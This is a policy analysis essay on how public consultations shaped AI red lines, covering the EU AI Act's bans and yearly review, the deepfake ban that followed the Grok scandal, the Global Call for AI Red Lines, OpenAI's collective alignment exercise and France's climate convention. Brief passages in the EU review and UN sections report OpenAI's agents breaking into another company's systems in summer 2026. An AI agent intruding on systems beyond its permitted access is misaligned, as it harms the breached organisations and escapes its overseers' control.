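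Outsiders can't easily trace what the responses changed because the Office asked its questions without publishing draft guidelines to compare with the final ones. They can only check whether respondents' points appear in the guidelines, and the AI Act's preamble had already addressed several of those points. The preamble classifies fatigue as a physical state, which settles the question about software that detects tired drivers. It also rules out using a short delay to evade the ban on real-time identification.

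The guidelines do go further on that last point, treating a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This addresses respondents' request for a minimum time but doesn't set one. The consultation may have prompted the addition, but any careful lawyer writing guidelines on the term "real-time" would have had to address delays anyway.

### The yearly review of the EU's bans

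Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change, using an "objective and participative" method. Few consultations are backed by a legal commitment, although the Commission only has to assess the list and report its findings. Its first assessment is the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

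The Commission set two conditions for adding a ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without already falling under Article 5, and other EU laws must not already address it. Even then, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend the Act. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by itself, so a consultation can lead to stricter rules much more easily than to a new ban.

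Most governments at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They argued that the bans had applied only since February and that the rules for enforcing them would not start until August 2026. The Commission also ran a consultation, mainly about high-risk systems, from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses.

Slightly more than 10% of respondents, roughly 55 to 60 people and organisations, proposed new bans. The Commission writes that "a significant number" considered the existing list sufficient, but according to a footnote, this includes everyone who did not comment on the question. A company that wrote only about credit scoring therefore counted as satisfied with the EU's rules on emotion recognition. The report does not give the number of respondents who actually endorsed the list.

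The table shows what happened to some of the suggestions.

| Suggested ban | Commission's response |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in migration and other sensitive settings | Monitor; no evidence that the high-risk rules are too weak |
| "Dark patterns" and addictive design | Monitor; existing bans cover the worst cases and other laws may cover more |
| AI intended to develop or distribute malware (from one member state) | Monitor; other EU laws seem to cover the risks |
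| AI used to manage migration | Does not seem to meet the threshold for a ban |
| Voice clones in consumer products | Does not seem to meet the threshold for a ban |
| AI-generated personas that spread political messages | Does not seem to meet the threshold for a ban |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | Existing bans do not cover it; potential gap |

The Commission's reply is better than most consultations receive, because it shows what the Commission rejected and often why. But some of the reasons are weak. For example, the Commission declined to ban emotion recognition in migration because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people's rights. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody could have supplied that evidence.

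Respondents also raised AI companions and chatbots that offer mental health support. One of the Irish youth juries wanted to stop them from giving health advice. The Commission answered that the most harmful ones may already fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation, that some count as medical devices, and that it will monitor the rest.

As well as collecting opinions, the Commission reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD's AI incident monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% deserved a closer look, and around two-thirds of those, or roughly 760, were relevant to the bans. The review exposed the gap on sexual images that several respondents had raised. The bans on manipulation and exploitation do not apply when a system makes a picture of someone without influencing that person's behaviour.

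For red lines on AI behaviour, the malware suggestion came closest. Two months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so governments may see that suggestion differently at the next review, which the Commission has said is due in 2026.

### What produced the ban on AI-made sexual images

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act also bans AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent, and child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, which mainly simplifies and postpones parts of the Act. In the table below, the dates of the consultation and the review come from the European Commission's report, and the 10 and 11 March dates come from The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The dates of the Omnibus proposal, the full Parliament's vote and the deal come from Digital Policy Alert's *European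 Parliament adopted position on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Respondents to the Commission's consultation raise AI-made nude images |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus without the ban |
| Early 2026 | Outrage over sexual images made with Grok |
| 10 March 2026 | The Council adds the ban to its position |
| 11 March 2026 | Parliament follows; the Commission confirms that existing law has a gap |
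| 26 March 2026 | The full Parliament adopts its position |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's yearly review reports a "potential regulatory gap" |

The best explanation is the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to digitally undress women in photographs. According to The Next Web, France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. France and Spain pushed for the ban, and together with Germany and Slovakia they threatened to block the whole package unless it included the ban.

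The Council added the ban the day before the Commission admitted the gap in a letter to a member of Parliament. This casts doubt on The Next Web's claim that the letter provided the political impetus. The governments may have known what the letter would say, but four of them were already using their votes to get the ban.

Parliament's role is less clear. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* describes Parliament's political groups as still divided while outrage over Grok grew. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the package through committee, later said in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that a ban on such apps was "something that our citizens expect". He was probably right, but his statement cites no poll or consultation. The final vote of 423 to 57, reported in Digital Policy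 Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, covered the whole package, so it does not measure support for the ban.

The consultation was clearly not enough on its own, since the Commission had the warnings four months before it proposed the Omnibus and still left the ban out. Its yearly review can't have caused the ban either, because it came out 13 days after the deal. The review still describes the Omnibus timetable as under negotiation, so officials had probably finished writing it before the deal. This is a guess, but the consultation and incident analysis may have helped the Commission answer quickly when Parliament asked about the gap.

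The new ban is also a red line only in a loose sense. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that both Parliament and the Council wanted it to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards. A company could keep selling a powerful image generator if its filters reliably stopped such pictures. Under Schuett and colleagues' strict definition, that makes the ban a capability threshold rather than a red line. The exception is sensible because almost any good image generator could produce these pictures if nothing prevented it.

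Governments and Parliament reached a deal eight weeks after the Council's first move. Organisers of a consultation can't control when a scandal will make politicians want a ban, but they can prepare a precise one in advance, with loopholes closed and costs estimated.

### Paris, the Global Call and the UN

Public voting for the Paris AI summit ended three months before governments met there on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries then signed a statement that called for AI to be safe, ethical and trustworthy, among other things, but set no red lines. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The statement partly overlaps with popular ideas from the consultation, such as harmonising ethics and global governance, but diplomats had used similar language for years.

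The poll in which 44 organisations put binding red lines first can't have influenced the statement, because it opened four days after the summit ended. It was more directly connected to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, since The Future Society helped to run the poll and, seven months later, helped to launch the Call. The result gave campaigners who already supported red lines a figure to cite, and may have persuaded them that other organisations would join. But scientists had already published the IDAIS list in 2024, and the Call's organisers were working on AI risks before the poll, so they might well have launched the Call anyway.

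The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up for governments and others to exchange views, so it was not meant to produce a treaty. Military AI was outside its scope, including autonomous weapons and nuclear command, two of the Call's examples. The requests participants made at that month's Geneva session on red lines did not commit any government.

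Governments will almost certainly miss the Call's end-of-2026 deadline for an international agreement. In November, António Guterres set a one-year deadline for a framework on AI risks. If governments meet it, the framework will arrive about 11 months after the Call's deadline, and it may not forbid anything. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions is even narrower.

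Guterres's request resembles what the Call's signatories wanted, but it is hard to credit them with it. He had asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons long before the Call, and the break-ins of summer 2026 gave every government a reason to discuss AI risks. The campaign did bring the term "red lines" to many diplomats' attention. But no government had promised to meet the Call's deadline, so they face few consequences for missing it.

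### OpenAI's rules for its models

Companies can change their own rules much faster than governments can amend a law. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. Some of its rules are close to behaviour red lines, because neither users nor the developers who build on the models can override them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each without having read the Model Spec, and explained their choices. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

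People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

If the 80% counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%, and participants disagreed with the model on about one pair in five. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec, and OpenAI concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like, regardless of what the Model Spec says.

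OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways:

- **Automated.** A language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to those of the participants.
- **Led by a researcher.** A person read the participants' answers and drafted changes. A language model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

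The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method would be slow with many more participants. Neither method included the obvious last step of showing participants the proposed rules and asking whether the rules reflected what they meant.

Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI services company OwnYourAI, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them, so the change clarifies the rule without altering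 what it forbids.

The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has two other passages that fit the results. Under one, the model should respond supportively to indirect signs of self-harm, such as when a user who has lost their job asks where to buy rope. The other is an example in which the model may criticise "conversion therapy" as pseudoscience. Neither passage mentions the exercise, and OpenAI's reviewers also considered changes that the company was already making. The passages match the results more closely than anything in the EU guidelines does, but participants may not have been the main reason for the match.

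OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests. According to OwnYourAI, many participants wanted political content tailored to individuals. The company considered this too risky because someone could use it to target voters on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle to allow it but postponed the change, and the October edition still bars it.

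OpenAI had the final say over what to do with the results. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that same month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely. Even if the feature had launched, the exercise would not have been the obvious cause, because the Model Spec notes that users had been asking for it since May 2024. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for waiting, since participants had judged individual answers without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

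OpenAI does fairly well on the reasoned reply because it explained its method, admitted its limitations and published the data. It does worse on commitment. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had already credited outside feedback with helping to shape an earlier edition, but that did not bind OpenAI to accept any result. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve them, so the public has no vote.

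OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the exercise had the least influence at the top, where red lines would belong. There are good reasons not to let 1,000 people loosen a rule against helping to build weapons, but the same policy makes it harder for them to add a prohibition that nobody can override.

Anthropic tried a different approach in its Collective Constitutional AI project, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Participants proposed principles for a model and voted on them. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard ones. This is a traceable change in a model, which is more direct than a revised document. But the project was an experiment, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting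 them. OpenAI's new wording is a small exception.

### What happened to juries' recommendations

In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people considered AI in health care and made 25 recommendations. To measure the jury's influence, someone would have to check how the health authorities responded to each recommendation and whether they had already planned to do what they accepted.

The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate has left a much fuller record. Its members proposed bans, though not on AI, and the public could follow what became of them. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery worked on how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, while being fair to poorer people. President Emmanuel Macron made a stronger commitment to the assembly than most governments have made to theirs, promising to put its proposals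 "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation.

The convention made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three within days and accepted the other 146, but ministers and parliament later weakened many of those. In July 2021, parliament passed a climate law that contained some of the proposals.

| The convention's proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes |
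| Make "ecocide", or severe damage to nature, a crime | The law created a lesser offence |
| Lower the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Macron rejected it |
| Tax large dividends at 4% to pay for climate measures | Macron rejected it |
| Write into the constitution that France "guarantees" the protection of the environment | The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, and the government gave up |

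French law now forbids some short flights, but most of the flights that members of the convention wanted to end still operate, so the government can accurately say it adopted the ban and members can accurately say the government dropped it. A count that lists every proposal as "kept" or "dropped" hides this difference. Publishing the original wording next to the final wording, with the reason for each change, is more informative. When members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

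The constitutional proposal failed for another reason. Macron supported it but couldn't promise it would pass, because it needed the approval of the Senate, which he didn't control. The Senate objected to the word "guarantees" because of the legal obligations it might create. Members of parliament also had a fair argument for changing the proposals, since voters had elected them but not the convention.

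Ordinary amendments would probably have caused less anger without the promise of "no filter". A minister who sets up a jury on AI red lines would do better to promise only what is in their own power. For example, they could promise to introduce the jury's three highest-ranked bans in parliament, in the jury's own words, and to publish a written answer to every other recommendation within six months. Parliament could still reject the bans, but the public would see who voted against them.
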